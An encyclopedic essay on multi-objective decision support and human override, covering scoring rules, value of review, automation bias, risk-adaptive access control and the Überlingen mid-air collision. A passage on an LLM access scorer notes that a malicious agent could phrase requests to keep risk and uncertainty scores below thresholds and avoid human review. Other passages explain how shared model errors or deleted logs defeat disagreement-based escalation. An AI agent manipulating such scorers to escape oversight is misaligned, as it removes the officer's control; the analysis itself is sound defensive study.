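# Human override and adjudication in AI systems that weigh competing objectives

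## What it means to score one body of evidence under two objectives

A decision-support system is software that scores a situation or recommends an action but leaves the decision to a person or a set policy. Banks use such systems to pick out suspicious payments, hospitals to help read scans, courts to estimate whether a defendant will return for trial, and aircraft crews to avoid collisions. The systems may use machine learning, fixed formulas or tables. Many serve more than one objective. The operator of a computer network wants both security assurance (a low chance of a breach, and little damage if one happens) and operational continuity (a service or mission that runs without interruption). The same piece of evidence can favour drastic action on one of these objectives and no action on the other.

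Designers can settle such a conflict beforehand with a rule that merges or ranks the scores. They can also provide for escalation, in which the system passes a case to a person when a stated condition holds. Most real systems combine the two. Research on these approaches includes the mathematics of choosing among conflicting criteria, the economics of acquiring more information, and the psychology of people who work with machine advice.

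### One server, two scores

Suppose monitoring software flags a company server that has begun sending data to an unfamiliar address at night. All figures here are fictitious. Given the evidence, the chance that an intruder controls the server is 0.3, and an unchecked breach would cost 200,000. The operator can leave the server alone, isolate it from the network, or restrict its traffic. Isolating it ends any breach but also stops the services that run on it, which costs 80,000. Restricting its traffic slows those services, which costs 10,000, and reduces the loss from a breach to 50,000.

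| Option | Expected breach loss | Cost of disruption | Expected total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave alone | 0.3 × 200,000 = 60,000 | 0 | 60,000 |
| Restrict traffic | 0.3 × 50,000 = 15,000 | 10,000 | 25,000 |
| Isolate | 0 | 80,000 | 80,000 |

A scorer concerned only with security uses the breach column and ranks isolation first, while one concerned only with continuity uses the disruption column and ranks leaving the server alone first and isolation last. Both use the same log and the same 0.3, and both do the arithmetic correctly. Neither ranks restriction first, although it has by far the lowest total across the two columns.

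Security teams are expected to weigh data security, availability and business continuity together. *Design Principles for the Construction of a Benchmark Evaluating Security Operation Capabilities* (2026), a plan for testing AI agents on this work, requires an agent to cite log records to support its interpretation of an attack and to justify its containment steps against all three considerations.

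### Four ways to reconcile the scores

Let R(x) be the expected breach loss of an option x, and C(x) its cost of disruption. *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman, 2025) compares three of the four methods in almost the same notation.

A **weighted sum** multiplies each objective's score by a weight and adds the results:

minimise C(x) + λR(x)

The weight λ is the amount of disruption that the operator would accept to avoid one unit of expected breach loss. At λ = 1, the formula gives the total costs in the table, and restriction has the lowest. Restriction still has the lowest total for any λ between about 0.22 and 4.67, so the designer of this rule happens to have a lot of room for error. Below that range, leaving the server alone has the lowest total, and above it, isolation does.

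Someone must put both scores on a common scale and then fix λ in advance. Money is the common scale here, but a real system may have to compare a risk score from 0 to 100 with minutes of downtime. *Comparing Scalar Objective Functions for Multi-Criteria Engineering Optimization* (2026) points out that the effect of a weight depends strongly on how the designer scales the criteria. *Lexicographic Minimum-Violation Motion Planning using Signal Temporal Logic* (2026), on route planning for vehicles, adds that good weights vary from scenario to scenario and that people easily misread them. In *A Practical Guide to Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Planning*, Hayes, Rădulescu and colleagues (2021) object that whoever sets the weights is guessing both what other people prefer and how the system will behave under those weights, which puts "decision power where it does not belong: with the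 engineers".

A **priority order** makes one objective always prevail over another when they conflict. In symbols:

lex min (R(x), C(x))

The abbreviation stands for lexicographic minimisation, named after the way a dictionary sorts words by their first letter and uses the next letter only to break a tie. The rule isolates the server if security comes first and leaves it alone if continuity does. Restriction cannot win under either order, because C(x) counts only among options with equal R(x), and exact ties between estimated losses are rare.

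Only the ranking must be decided in advance; no exchange rate is necessary. In radiotherapy planning, where doctors weigh the dose to a tumour against the dose to healthy organs, *Trading robustness* (2025) describes ranking the objectives as the point where the clinical decision is made, before any plan exists. The first phase of its method is softer, pursuing each objective only as far as a set clinical goal before moving to the next. A security goal of 20,000 in expected breach loss would soften the ranking for the server in the same way, because restriction meets that goal and continuity could then be considered.

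*Continuity-First Lexicographic Optimization for Home-Care Resource Allocation* (Kieu, Do and To, 2026) compares two methods of assigning caregivers to home visits on the same 48 synthetic cases. Both methods aim for few different caregivers per patient, little overtime and a good match between caregiver and task. One is a published weighted sum of these aims, and the other ranks them strictly in that order. The strict order did better than the weighted sum on both of the first two aims in 42 cases and did worse on neither in any case, but it gave a poorer match in all 48, by a median of 6.3%. Raising the weights on the first two aims from 1 to 8 made the weighted sum reproduce the strict order's result in 25 cases, and none of the weights tested reproduced it in all 48.

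That last finding depends on the weights they tried. For any finite list of options, a large enough weight gives the same choice as a priority order, as λ above 4.67 does for the server, but the next case may need a larger one. If some further measure removed a last 1,000 of expected breach loss at a cost of 70,000, only a λ above 70 would select it. No single score can reproduce a priority order over a continuous range of outcomes, a known result that Shakerinava and his co-authors build on. They also concede the main weakness of priority orders, which suit only objectives that nobody is willing to trade off. Few operators would accept another 70,000 of disruption by isolating the server instead of restricting it, just to avoid the last 15,000 of expected breach loss.

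A **hard constraint** is a limit that no gain on any objective can justify breaking:

minimise C(x) subject to R(x) ≤ δ

Someone must choose the limit δ. At 20,000 the rule restricts traffic, at 10,000 it isolates the server, and at 60,000 or more it leaves the server alone. Emmerich and Deutz (2024), in *Multicriteria Optimization and Decision Making*, describe constraints as splitting the options into feasible and infeasible ones before any comparison begins. There may be no feasible option left, a risk that *Novel insights into Pareto fronts in multiobjective topology optimization* (2026) notes for this whole family of methods. An operator who capped expected breach loss at 10,000 and disruption at 50,000 would have ruled out all three options. A designer who uses hard constraints therefore also needs to decide in advance what happens when no option meets all the limits. One obvious choice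 is to pass the case to a person.

Systems often combine these rules. *ASTOR* (2026), which concerns turning written requirements into mathematical form, treats requirements as hard constraints and handles preferences with either weights or priority tiers, where a gain in a lower tier cannot make up for a loss in a higher one.

The remaining method leaves the choice open and shows every **Pareto-optimal option**, meaning one that no other option improves on in one objective without being worse in another. Option a eliminates option b if R(a) ≤ R(b) and C(a) ≤ C(b), with at least one inequality strict. All three options for the server remain. A fourth, such as a reboot that cost 15,000 and left an expected breach loss of 50,000, would be eliminated because restriction has both a lower cost and a lower expected loss.

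Here the designer decides only which objectives count and how to measure them. The result is a list of alternatives, so somebody has to be available to choose one when the case arises. Power-grid control rooms are one setting for such lists. *A Survey of Multi-Objective Sequential Decision-Making* (2014) takes from decision analysis the argument that people find it much easier to choose among actual alternatives than to set weights, which requires judging hypothetical trade-offs.

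A list can also contain reasonable compromises that no weighted sum would select. Suppose restriction worked less well, costing 50,000 and leaving an expected breach loss of 30,000. It would still be Pareto-optimal, but it would beat leaving the server alone only if λ exceeded 1.67 and beat isolation only if λ were below 1, so no weight would select it. *The stochastic multi-gradient algorithm for multi-objective optimization* (2019) states that varying the weights is sure to find every Pareto-optimal option when all the objectives are convex (roughly, bowl-shaped), but may miss some otherwise.

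### When asking a person pays

All of these rules take the 0.3 as given. A person who examines the server might replace it with a better number, and the value of that examination can be calculated in advance.

A perfect reviewer finds an intruder in three cases out of ten. The cheapest response in those cases is to restrict traffic, which costs 60,000 (10,000 plus the remaining breach loss of 50,000), compared with 80,000 for isolation. In the other seven cases, the reviewer clears the server and the operator leaves it alone at no cost. The expected cost with perfect review is 0.3 × 60,000 = 18,000. The best choice without review has an expected cost of 25,000, so perfect review is worth up to 7,000.

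Now let the reviewer be right 90% of the time, whether or not there is an intruder. There are four possible results:

- An intruder is present and the reviewer finds it: 0.27 × 60,000 = 16,200.
- An intruder is present and the reviewer misses it: 0.03 × 200,000 = 6,000.
- The server is clean and the reviewer wrongly condemns it: 0.07 × 10,000 = 700.
- The server is clean and the reviewer clears it: 0.63 × 0 = 0.

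The sum is 22,900, so review is worth up to 2,100. An error rate of one in ten reduces the value of review by 70%, mostly because of missed intrusions. For a reviewer of accuracy a, the expected cost of following the verdict is 67,000 − 49,000a. This equals 25,000, the expected cost of restricting the traffic without review, when a is about 0.86. If the reviewer is less accurate than that, the operator does better to restrict the traffic without review.

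Decision theorists worked out the general form of this calculation in the 1950s and 1960s. Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Value of Information*, apply it to AI agents that must choose between acting and putting a question to their user. Let V(b) be the expected value of the best action under the present belief b. For a question q, average the value of the best action over the possible answers y, each weighted by its probability:

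VoI(q) = Σ p(y) · V(b after y) − V(b)

The agent asks a question q only if its value of information, VoI(q), exceeds the cost c of asking. This rule matched or beat the best hand-tuned confidence threshold in 18 of 20 conditions, which covered four kinds of task and several values of c.

The server example shows two problems with a confidence threshold, which escalates a case whenever the system is unsure enough. First, the threshold ignores the stakes. On a test machine with the same probability of 0.3 but costs a hundredth as large, the 90% reviewer is worth 21 instead of 2,100, though the system is exactly as unsure. Second, review is not worth most where the system is most unsure. Perfect review is worth 5,000 at a probability of 0.5, but its value peaks at about 9,300 at a probability of 1 in 15, where leaving the server alone and restricting it have the same expected cost and new information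 is most useful for choosing between them.

Review is worthwhile only if these gains exceed the combined cost of the delay and the reviewer's time. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (Wang, Liu and Wang, 2026) counts separate costs for each period of waiting, for interrupting the reviewer, and for the time the reviewer takes to answer. If interrupting and occupying the 90% reviewer costs 300 and each hour of waiting costs 600, review is not worthwhile when the answer takes longer than three hours.

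The calculation changes again when several cases compete for one person's attention. Review capacity is the number of cases that the available people can examine in a given time. The deferral rule, which designers write or a system learns from data, determines which cases are escalated. Wang and his co-authors prove that no method that scores each case separately can always give the best order, because each question delays the others. On 864 synthetic groups of three or four tasks, a policy that estimates how pairs of tasks delay each other cut average costs by 18% to 31% compared with three standard rules for when to ask. Their model assumes that the person always answers correctly, which is optimistic given the figures above.

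### Disagreement about facts, values and authority

Review of this kind helps when people or systems disagree about facts. Suppose two scorers use identical weights, but one puts the chance of an intrusion at 0.3 and the other at 0.05. The first will recommend restriction and the second no action, a disagreement that better evidence can settle.

Two scorers that agree on 0.3 but differ over λ disagree about values, and examining the log more closely will not resolve that. Hayes and colleagues illustrate the difference between disagreements about values and about facts with a household robot that smashes a vase. A single-score system could report only that swerving would have lowered its score by some amount, while a system that kept its objectives separate could report that swerving would have saved the vase but raised the chance of bumping into the family dog by 0.5%. The owner may think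 the 0.5% is an overestimate, which is a disagreement about facts, or may accept the figure and think the vase was worth the risk, in which case the trade-off was wrong.

Disagreement about **authority** concerns who may decide. The security team and the service's manager may agree on the probability and even on the costs, but each may believe the decision to run the risk is theirs. *An Evidence Model for Agentic Processes* (2026) describes planning, risk, security and compliance agents that confer before an action. It holds that the responsible human officer must review or ratify the formal acceptance of a risk, whatever the agents conclude. Even an analyst with perfect knowledge of the server could not accept the risk in that officer's place.

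An adjudicator is the person who settles a case when scores, readers or agents disagree, and each kind of disagreement calls for a different adjudicator. The task is most orderly when only facts are in dispute. In *AgentTriage* (2026), a study of diagnosing security failures in AI agents, two annotators independently labelled the same evidence in 126 cases using one codebook. They differed on at least one point in 17.5% of cases, which a third annotator settled using the same codebook. A manager who has to choose between a breach and an outage has no such codebook to apply.

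### Why two scorers can agree and both be wrong

Many systems escalate a case when scores or readers disagree, which treats agreement as a sign of safety. The reliability of that sign depends on where the scores come from. Suppose two detectors each miss 10% of intrusions. If their misses are independent, both miss the same intrusion 1% of the time. If they miss because an intruder has deleted log entries that both rely on, both miss it 10% of the time, and the second detector adds nothing. On the server, such a deletion could reduce the estimated probability of an intrusion to zero. Expected breach loss would then be zero for every option, so the security scorer would no longer favor isolation, and both scorers could rank leaving the server alone first, in which case no disagreement would trigger human review.

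Separate models can make the same errors even when no one has tampered with the log. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined multiple-choice answers from two public leaderboards. Among 71 models on one leaderboard, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with a third by chance. Among 349 models on the other, the figure was 42%, compared with 13% by chance. Errors overlapped more between models from the same company or with the same architecture, and between more accurate models. Some of this overlap may come from ambiguous questions or faulty answer keys, which would cause models to be marked wrong for the same reasonable answer.

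Shared blind spots become a practical problem when a designer combines scorers by vote. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that failed a question picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, below the best single model at 90.5%, although for 98.4% of the questions at least one model had the right answer. Exam questions are very different from intrusion alerts, but in both cases a vote among scorers with a common blind spot mostly counts the same error several times.

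### Override and automation bias

An override is a person's decision to act against a system's recommendation, whereas adjudication is a choice between conflicting recommendations. If a security tool recommends isolating a server, a continuity tool recommends no action and the duty manager picks one, the manager has adjudicated. If a combined system recommends restriction and the manager isolates the server instead, the manager has overridden the system.

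European law treats the power to override as a safeguard in its own right. The EU's AI Act requires that the people who oversee a high-risk system be able to "disregard, override or reverse" its output (European Commission, *Article 14*). This rule takes effect on 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses that the Act lists and on 2 August 2028 for AI inside regulated products (European Parliament, *AI Act* timeline, 2025, updated October 2026).

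The same article requires that overseers be able to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough. *Michael is better than Mehmet*, a study of hiring software, quotes the classic definition by Mosier and colleagues, which distinguishes two resulting errors. These are omission errors, in which a person overlooks a problem because the machine failed to flag it, and commission errors, in which a person follows a machine's wrong advice. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) explains that researchers can measure commission errors fairly cleanly by recording a person's judgment before the advice appears and counting how often the person abandons a correct judgment for a wrong suggestion.

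*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, reports an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI product. When the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced readers and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced readers, so expertise protected them only partly. The experimenters had made up the suggestions and kept the first ten correct to build trust, so these figures are not error rates for any hospital.

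The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a randomised experiment with 2,784 participants, who were less likely to correct wrong AI suggestions when a correction took extra work or when they already thought well of AI. *Stuck on Suggestions* cites mixed evidence on time pressure, with hurried people relying on the machine more in some studies and less in others.

Automation bias directly reduces the value of review, because a reviewer adds value only by sometimes changing the outcome. Suppose that in half of all cases the 90% reviewer accepts the recommendation to restrict traffic without reading it. The review is then worth 1,050 instead of 2,100. If delay and the reviewer's time cost 1,500, the operator loses 450 on each escalated case instead of gaining 600.

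## Access to classified information: security risk against operational need

A government classifies a document to keep it from adversaries (security assurance), but soldiers and analysts may need it to do their work (operational continuity). The traditional access rule puts security first by admitting a reader only if the reader's clearance is at least as high as the document's classification and the reader has a "need to know" the contents. Two designs from the 2000s would replace this rule with explicit estimates of risk, using formulas and written policy instead of modern AI. A 2025 design uses a language model to estimate the risk.

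### Why fixed rules produced exceptions

Commanders in the field regularly share classified information under poor security conditions because they believe the operational benefit outweighs the risk of a leak. Robert McGraw describes this practice in *Risk-Adaptable Access Control (RAdAC)* (2009), a proposal written with the US Department of Defense in mind. Software built on the fixed rule cannot weigh benefit against risk in this way. It treats every unmet requirement as too great a risk, even when withholding the information would damage national security more than releasing it.

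Exceptions therefore happen outside the software. *Fuzzy Multi-Level Security* (Cheng, Rohatgi and colleagues, 2007), a paper by IBM and Department of Defense researchers, explains that exceptions often wait on slow human approval and that their risk is hard to account for. Some organisations got used to acting without permission and asking for forgiveness afterwards. Others could avoid the delays only by giving staff near-blanket access in advance. The fixed rule also gives too much access to people who pass it, since most leaks of classified information come from people with high clearances.

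### The seven steps of RAdAC

McGraw defines operational need as the degree to which a mission's success depends on sharing the information. Security risk is, roughly, the probability that sharing it will have unintended consequences, such as disclosure to someone else. Under the old rule, a lack of need could only keep people out. In RAdAC a strong need can also let them in, so the system requires a measure of need and not just a yes or no. A request then goes through seven steps:

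1. The system estimates the security risk of granting the request. It scores the people, the equipment and the surroundings separately and also calculates a composite score.
2. It compares these scores with the limits that policy sets for the document.
3. If all the scores are acceptable, the system checks whether policy still requires proof of need. If not, it grants access immediately.
4. If any score is too high, the system checks whether policy allows operational need to outweigh that kind of risk under present conditions. If not, it refuses access.
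5. Where need matters, the system assesses it from facts such as the requester's unit, location or rank. It may also ask another person or an automated service to attest to the need.
6. It compares the result with the policy's criteria for sufficient need, and grants or refuses access.
7. It stores the decision and the reasons for it, so that the owners of the information can adjust the policy and the system can improve its estimates.

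Step 4 is the main departure from the old rule because it turns a hard constraint into a limit that can be relaxed under conditions set in advance. A policy might let need outweigh the risk of a weakly protected laptop but never the risk of an untrustworthy reader. It might also relax a limit only for troops under heavy fire, who in McGraw's example may need information however likely it is to leak. The limits could tighten again if there were signs of a cyberattack on the organisation.

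A person may take part at step 5, when a supervisor or other authority attests that the requester needs the document. In the terms of the previous section, the supervisor settles a question of fact. The supervisor does not have to weigh need against secrecy, because the policy's writers settled that question of values when they decided how much need justifies how much risk.

This division of labour depends on supervisors answering honestly despite having a stake in the result. A supervisor shares in the success of the mission, while a leak may mostly hurt other units. McGraw concedes that commanders may understand the local consequences of sharing but are unlikely to understand the consequences for the whole organisation. RAdAC addresses this by estimating the risk separately from the supervisor's judgment, which works only if the estimate includes the harm to others. Attestation also takes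 time, and McGraw wants almost all access decisions to be instantaneous.

RAdAC was an untested proposal. McGraw called the process "notional" and did not expect full implementation before 2016. RAdAC still needed reliable risk calculations, a way to translate policymakers' intentions into machine-readable rules, and a way to resolve conflicts between policies from different authorities. It also faced legal and cultural objections to giving uncleared people classified information under any conditions.

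Kandala, Sandhu and Bhamidipati (2011), in *An Attribute Based Framework for Risk-Adaptive Access Control Models*, note that the original description lacked a precise formal model and supply one. Their sample policy uses two US alert scales on which a lower number means a more serious situation. It permits reading only when the alert level for computer networks is 3, 4 or 5 and the level for military readiness is 3, 2 or 1. Access therefore requires a military emergency and no serious threat to the network. However, the policy still requires a sufficient clearance and adds a ceiling on risk, so it is stricter than the old rule and does not show need outweighing risk as in step 4. The model also lets an approved authority override the system's decision under specific conditions, which goes further than attesting to a need.

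### Fuzzy MLS: charging for exceptions

Multi-level security, or MLS, is the standard name for systems built on clearance levels. The "fuzzy" version that Cheng and his co-authors proposed gives each request a number:

risk = probability of damage × value of damage

Two boundaries, one soft and one hard, divide the scale. The system allows any request below the soft boundary and refuses any request above the hard boundary. In one or more bands between them, it allows access but takes precautions, such as closer auditing, isolating the software that handles the document, or slowing the flow of information to the user. Security officers can move the boundaries when the organisation's tolerance for risk changes.

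The system can also give each user a line of risk credit, like the limit on a credit card, and deduct from it for access in the middle bands. Managers periodically compare what a user achieved with the risk credit used, and may then raise or lower the limit. Cheng and his co-authors also sketch a market in which users could buy and sell units of risk. No supervisor has to attest to the need for each document, because the requester decides whether it is worth part of a limited budget.

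Suppose an analyst with level 4 clearance requests a level 5 document. The boundaries, the credit and the request are invented, but the formulas and their settings come from the paper's worked sample. Each level multiplies the damage from a leak by ten, so a level 5 document is worth 10⁵ = 100,000. The system first calculates a "temptation index", which rises with the sensitivity of the document and falls with the trustworthiness of the reader:

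TI = 10^(document level − clearance level) / (11 − document level) = 10/6 ≈ 1.67

It then converts the index to a probability that the reader will deliberately leak the document:

P₁ = 1 / (1 + e^(3 − TI)) ≈ 0.21

A second probability, P₂, covers careless disclosure beyond what the organisation will accept from someone with this reader's need. The analyst's need is strong, so let P₂ be zero. The risk is then 0.21 × 100,000 = 21,000. With a soft boundary of 6,000 and a hard boundary of 50,000, the same document produces different results for different readers:

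| Reader's clearance | Estimated probability of a leak | Risk | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Level 5 | 0.056 | 5,600 | Access without charge |
| Level 4 | 0.21 | 21,000 | Access, with a charge of 15,000 |
| Level 3 | Almost 1 | Almost 100,000 | Refusal |

The charge is the risk above the soft boundary, 21,000 − 6,000 = 15,000. If the analyst began with a credit of 40,000, the charge leaves 25,000. A second request with the same charge would leave 10,000, and the system would refuse a third unless a manager increased the credit.

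A greater need to read a document lowers the calculated risk. If the analyst had little reason to read about the subject and P₂ were 0.1, the combined probability would be 0.21 + 0.1 − 0.21 × 0.1 = 0.289, and the charge would be 22,900. Even the strongest need cannot get a level 3 reader past the hard boundary, whereas step 4 of RAdAC could allow access. The temptation index also grows without limit as a document's level approaches the top of the scale, here 11. Cheng and his co-authors think machines should not make access decisions about documents that sensitive.

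They state that the organisation's total risk always stays below the sum of everyone's credit, but that does not follow if the system deducts credit only for risk above the soft boundary. A level 5 reader could then open a hundred such documents and create 560,000 of expected damage without losing any credit. The prototype instead deducted the whole estimated risk of each request, which enforces the cap. But a credit of 40,000 would then cover only seven documents that the level 5 reader already has the clearance to see, so ordinary work would require much more credit.

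The researchers built the prototype into System S, an experimental IBM system for analysing large streams of data. A user submitted a question and the maximum risk they would accept, and the software proposed ways to answer within that limit. The prototype showed that the calculations could run in a working system. It produced no evidence on whether people spend risk credit wisely or whether leaks become rarer.

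### How much the guessed probabilities matter

Cheng and his co-authors are frank about the probabilities, writing that "All access control policies and decisions are guesses". They require only that a request with a higher index get a higher probability. The old rule also relies on guesses, but they are cruder. It in effect assigns a leak probability of 0 to everyone who passes and 1 to everyone who fails. This is a good argument for writing the guesses down, so that people can correct them with experience.

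It is a weaker argument for trusting the cap. The sample settings give a 4.7% chance of a deliberate leak each time the most trusted reader opens the least sensitive document, which is far too high to be a literal forecast. Numbers like these can be good enough for ranking requests and still be wrong about the total damage by a large factor.

In the example, the budget is sensitive to the 3 in the formula for P₁, a setting that somebody has to choose. At 3, the analyst's credit of 40,000 covers two requests. At 2, the charge per request rises to about 35,700 and the credit covers one. At 4, the charge falls to about 2,800 and the credit covers 14. The ranking of readers is the same in all three cases. An administrator could shift the boundaries to compensate, but would need to know which setting was closest to the truth, which is hard to learn because leaks are rare and may go undiscovered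 for years.

Individual scores also miss the damage that can occur when several documents of low sensitivity together reveal something much more sensitive, a long-standing problem in multi-level security. Counting every access against a reader's risk budget captures some of this for one reader, and Cheng and his co-authors suggest giving each document a small probability of belonging to a higher level. Separate budgets would still not show that two readers had each obtained half of the same secret.

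### What happens when people grant themselves access

Hospitals provide some of the best evidence on exceptions in daily use. Their record systems often include "break-glass" access, named after the glass cover on a fire alarm. *A Portable, Patient-Possessed Health Record* (2026) describes it as a way for clinicians to override normal access controls in true emergencies, provided that they give a reason, the system logs the access and someone reviews it later. The user may also have to enter additional login details, as the American Medical Association explains in *Are “Break-the-Glass” functions required for employee EHR access?*

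Hospital systems allow access in cases of doubt, whereas most safety-critical systems refuse it. Lillian Røstad argues in a doctoral thesis, *Access Control in Healthcare Information Systems* (2009), that this is because care is unpredictable and, in a crisis, the availability of information takes precedence over privacy. The hospital systems also involve no AI or risk score. The figures below therefore cannot predict how often intelligence staff would use a similar exception, but they do show what can happen once an exception is easy to use.

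Norwegian hospitals separate emergency access from a milder exception for legitimate work that the normal rules don't cover. In both cases users grant themselves access and state a reason. Rostad and Edsberg (2006) examined the logs of one hospital's record system in *A Study of Access Control Requirements for Healthcare Systems* and found that exceptions were too frequent and widespread to be considered exceptional. The logs were also too large, and many of the reasons too uninformative, to audit for misuse.

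*Tilgangsstyring av elektronisk pasientjournal* (Hystad, 2014), a Norwegian master's thesis on access to patient records, reports counts from Røstad's later work at eight hospitals. In one month, staff used the milder exception 54,096 times, in 17% of all record views, and emergency access 67 times. Hystad also obtained logs from a hospital trust in southern Norway that had recently adopted rules tied more closely to treatment decisions. Over two months in 2013, its staff made 33,577 exceptional accesses, only 180 of them through the emergency function.

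Most of the stated reasons were routine. Staff chose internal control or quality assurance 10,031 times, an enquiry from the patient's clinician 6,733 times, and follow-up work 4,844 times. Secretaries averaged about 20 exceptional accesses each, compared with fewer than 8 for senior doctors. Much of this looks like ordinary administrative work that the access rules did not provide for.

The counts do not show how many accesses were improper, and the reasons users selected are unreliable evidence. Users told Hystad that the menu lacked suitable reasons and that people could pick the wrong one. Norway's Office of the Auditor General (Riksrevisjonen) examined four other hospital trusts in *Styring og kontroll av tilgang til helseopplysninger i elektroniske pasientjournaler* (2014). It found that the software accepted any word or character as a reason, and that none of the trusts checked its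 logs systematically on its own initiative. It concluded that a trust would discover snooping almost by chance.

They also found that when one employee at the University Hospital of North Norway used the milder exception to open a record, the record became available to other staff for 24 hours, across the boundary between physical and mental health care. The software thus turned an employee's decision about one patient's care into a much wider disclosure.

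Reviewing every exception would require a lot of staff. Hystad's trust produced nearly 17,000 exceptions a month, and checking them at an assumed five minutes each would take about 1,400 hours, the monthly work of nine or ten people. Software can reduce this work by picking out suspicious patterns. In a pilot in Oslo, a program scored 7.3 million record views and gave 150 of them especially high scores, and 29 cases went to managers for follow-up. Hystad questions why it found so few, since in two Norwegian surveys 13.6% and 17.6% of users said they had read confidential information without a professional reason. The surveys and the pilot measure different things, but the gap is large enough that a low number of alerts is weak evidence that misuse is rare.

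Closer monitoring meant to protect privacy can also interfere with care, even when it never refuses a request. In one of the surveys that Hystad cites, 5.1% of respondents had at least once avoided reading information that they should have read, because the log would identify them. In another, 14.7% agreed at least partly that logging had stopped them from reading something they needed for their work.

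Risk credit would limit how many exceptions one person could make, which break-glass access does not. But a hospital could hardly deny a clinician access in an emergency because the month's credit had run out. For routine exceptions, Rostad and Edsberg suggest using the informative reasons in the log to rewrite the rules so that common needs no longer require an exception. This leaves fewer cases to review, though someone still has to read the log and change the policy.

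### A language model scores the request

AI agents raise this problem in a new form because they can propose tasks that no existing policy covers. *Uncertainty-Aware, Risk-Adaptive Access Control for Agentic Systems*, by Cisco researchers Fleming, Kundu and Kompella (2025), proposes using a language model to judge access requests for such tasks. The design builds on task-based access control, which grants only the permissions a task requires, and only for as long as the task lasts.

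An agent submits its goal, and the language model drafts a list of the tools and permissions that the task needs. Each tool has a risk score that reflects its importance to the business, and the model combines these scores, for instance by taking the highest. It also estimates its own uncertainty on a scale from 0 to 1. This estimate could come from the variation between repeated answers, from disagreement among several models, or from the model's own assessment of how new and complex the request is. The deferral rule is short:

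escalate if R > θ_risk or v > θ_uncertainty

Here R is the combined risk, v is the uncertainty, and each θ is a threshold that the organisation sets. A human security officer reviews escalated requests, and the system approves all others.

The paper gives two invented examples, with thresholds of 8.0 for risk and 0.6 for uncertainty. In one, an agent wants to isolate a compromised database, copy its outgoing traffic to a safe environment for analysis, and restore a replacement from backup. Changing the firewall has a risk of 9.5, restoring the backup has a risk of 7.0, and the model's uncertainty is 0.75, so the request goes to an officer. The officer approves it, and the agent receives permission that might last ten minutes. In the other, an agent wants to count new sales leads and post the total in a chat channel. The highest risk is 3.0 and the uncertainty is 0.10, so the system on its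 own approves the request.

The paper offers these examples as illustrations and reports no experiment. They do not test the "or" in the rule, because the database request exceeds both thresholds and the sales request exceeds neither. A rule that required both high risk and high uncertainty would have given the same results. The two rules differ only on requests that exceed one threshold but not the other, which the proposed rule sends to the officer. This protects against errors the model makes with low uncertainty on dangerous tasks, but it also takes up the officer's time with uncertain cases where little is at stake.

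The rule lacks three elements of the older designs. It has no measure of operational need, so the officer has to judge whether the task is worth its risk as well as whether the model's plan is sound. It also has no hard limit above which the system refuses automatically, and no credit that runs out. Using the highest tool score makes this problem worse, because a task that uses ten tools with a risk of 7.9 each scores no higher than a task that uses one such tool.

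The design therefore depends heavily on the officer. If a company's agents proposed 2,000 new tasks a day and 5% crossed a threshold, the officer would need almost 17 hours a day to review them at ten minutes each. Fleming and his co-authors recognise the risk of alert fatigue and recommend showing the officer the reasons for each escalation. The officer would also see the model's plan and its stated uncertainty, which could allow the automation bias described in the previous section.

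The uncertainty score is another guessed probability. Fleming and colleagues leave for future work the question of whether the stated uncertainty matches the model's actual error rate. Measuring disagreement among several models would not reveal a mistake they all share. Fleming and colleagues also warn that a malicious agent could word its request to manipulate the model, and they suggest using separate models to plan the task and assess its risk. If the manipulation kept both scores below their thresholds, the system would approve the request without the officer seeing it.

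## Aircraft collision avoidance: safety against undisturbed traffic

Controllers on the ground keep airliners at set distances from one another, and separate equipment on board warns the pilots if two aircraft come dangerously close anyway. This equipment is called an airborne collision avoidance system (ACAS), and the type that large airliners carry is the Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS). TCAS first announces nearby traffic. If the danger persists, it issues a resolution advisory, an instruction to climb, descend or limit vertical speed, which the pilots carry out by hand.

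An advisory that takes an aircraft away from its assigned altitude disrupts the controller's plan. A system that gives early and frequent alerts protects against more collisions but disturbs a lot of traffic that was never in danger, so its designers have to balance safety against leaving traffic undisturbed. Pilots have a more urgent problem when the controller and TCAS give them opposite instructions.

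### The collision over Überlingen

On the night of 1 July 2002, a Tupolev 154 was carrying 60 passengers and nine crew from Moscow to Barcelona, and a Boeing 757 cargo aircraft with two pilots was flying from Bergamo to Brussels. Both were at 36,000 feet over southern Germany, on courses that crossed at right angles, and one controller in Zurich was responsible for both.

That controller was working alone at two workstations while a colleague rested, a practice that managers had tolerated for years. Maintenance had disabled the visual conflict warning and the main telephone lines. Controllers in Karlsruhe received a warning on their own system about two minutes before the collision but could not get through to Zurich. *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004), from the German accident investigators at the BFU, states that the Tupolev needed an order to descend at least 103 seconds before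 the collision to keep the required distance. The order came 43 seconds before the collision, according to the countdown in the appendices (*Reconstruction of flightpath of B757-200 and TU154M according to radardata*).

| Seconds before collision | Tupolev | Boeing |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | TCAS announces traffic | TCAS announces traffic |
| 43 | The controller orders a rapid descent to 35,000 feet | |
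| 36 | TCAS advises a climb just as the descent begins | TCAS advises a descent, and the pilot complies |
| 33 | The copilot points out the advisory, and the instructor in command answers that the controller is guiding them down | |
| 29 | The controller repeats the order, and the crew acknowledges it | |
| 22 | | TCAS advises a faster descent |
| 19 | The controller reports traffic ahead to the right, but the Boeing is to the left | |
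| 13 | | The crew reports its TCAS descent, but the controller misses the message |
| 8 | TCAS advises a faster climb | |
| 0 | Collision at 34,890 feet | Collision at 34,890 feet |

All 71 people on the two aircraft died.

The two crews had learned different rules. The Boeing operator's manual required crews to respond immediately to an advisory and forbade them to manoeuvre in the opposite direction. They could disregard an advisory only if they had positively identified the other aircraft and clearly did not need to change course. The Tupolev manual described keeping a lookout and obeying the controller as the most important means of avoiding a collision, and TCAS as an additional instrument. It listed the response to a "climb" advisory under the heading "Recommendation to the crew".

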